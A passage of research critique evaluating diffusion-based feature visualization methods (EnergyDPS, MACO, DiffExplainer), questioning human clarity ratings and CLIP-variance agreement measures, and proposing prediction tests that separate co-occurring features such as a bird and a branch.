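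A diffusion prior doesn't guarantee a high rating. DiffExplainer uses Stable Diffusion, yet three of the four people rated it below MACO. EnergyDPS's lead over DiffExplainer, which ranges from 0.46 to 1.42 among the human raters, is also more consistent than its lead over MACO. How a method searches, or which diffusion model it uses, must also matter.

To measure whether raters agreed on a meaning, the study converted their descriptions into CLIP text embeddings and computed the variance, giving more weight to descriptions with higher ratings. The variance was 0.2917 for MACO, 0.2643 for DiffExplainer and 0.2505 for EnergyDPS, where lower values mean closer agreement. EnergyDPS's value is 14% below MACO's but only 5% below DiffExplainer's. Whether a 5% difference is meaningful is hard to tell without error estimates or the variance for descriptions of unrelated images. Vague descriptions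 such as "an animal outdoors" could also lower the variance while giving little information about the feature.

The raters didn't judge the photographs that activated each feature most, although the study used them for comparison elsewhere. Since photographs had outperformed synthetic images in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, they would have been the most useful baseline. If the photographs had received an average rating of 3.5, for example, clarity would not have been a reason to generate images instead.

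### Clear images that mislead

Synthetic images can help people predict a network's responses even when people don't find the images clear. Borowski and colleagues asked participants how intuitive the synthetic images seemed as explanations of responses to photographs. Opinions varied widely and were neutral on average, yet the images helped participants choose the right photograph far more often than chance. The researchers themselves were often surprised that participants had found the right answer. A method that raters dislike may therefore convey more information than its ratings suggest.

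With a strong prior, the greater danger is that raters will attribute to the network something the prior added. Asking raters whether the images share a concept is of some use as a test of guidance, because four unguided samples from a broad diffusion model would usually have little in common. If four guided images all show birds on branches, the guidance probably caused the resemblance, but raters can't tell whether the prior added the branches. Using more raters would make the average rating more precise but wouldn't solve this problem.

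A careful viewer will hesitate to name what a poor image shows if it is only a tangle of beak-like fragments, because the evidence looks incomplete. But a diffusion model fills in the rest of the bird, the branch and the leaves behind it, all equally sharp, so the viewer can't see which parts the unit required.

A prediction test can catch such mistakes only if its pictures separate things that usually occur together. The covering test separates them only by chance, because the unit's activation determines where the squares go. If one square hides the bird and the other hides empty sky, a viewer who believes the unit needs a bird on a branch will still answer correctly. A researcher could instead cover the bird in one copy and the branch in the other, or show a bird on bare ground next to an empty branch. A viewer who thought the unit detected branches would then choose wrongly every time,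 and one who had learned only "a bird on a branch" would have to guess.

Such a test could compare EnergyDPS images, MACO images and the most activating photographs at matched activation, with a control group that sees no examples. It should also record viewers' confidence, as Borowski and colleagues did on a three-point scale. If viewers of the EnergyDPS images were more confident than the others but no more accurate, the diffusion prior would be making the explanations more persuasive without making them more informative.
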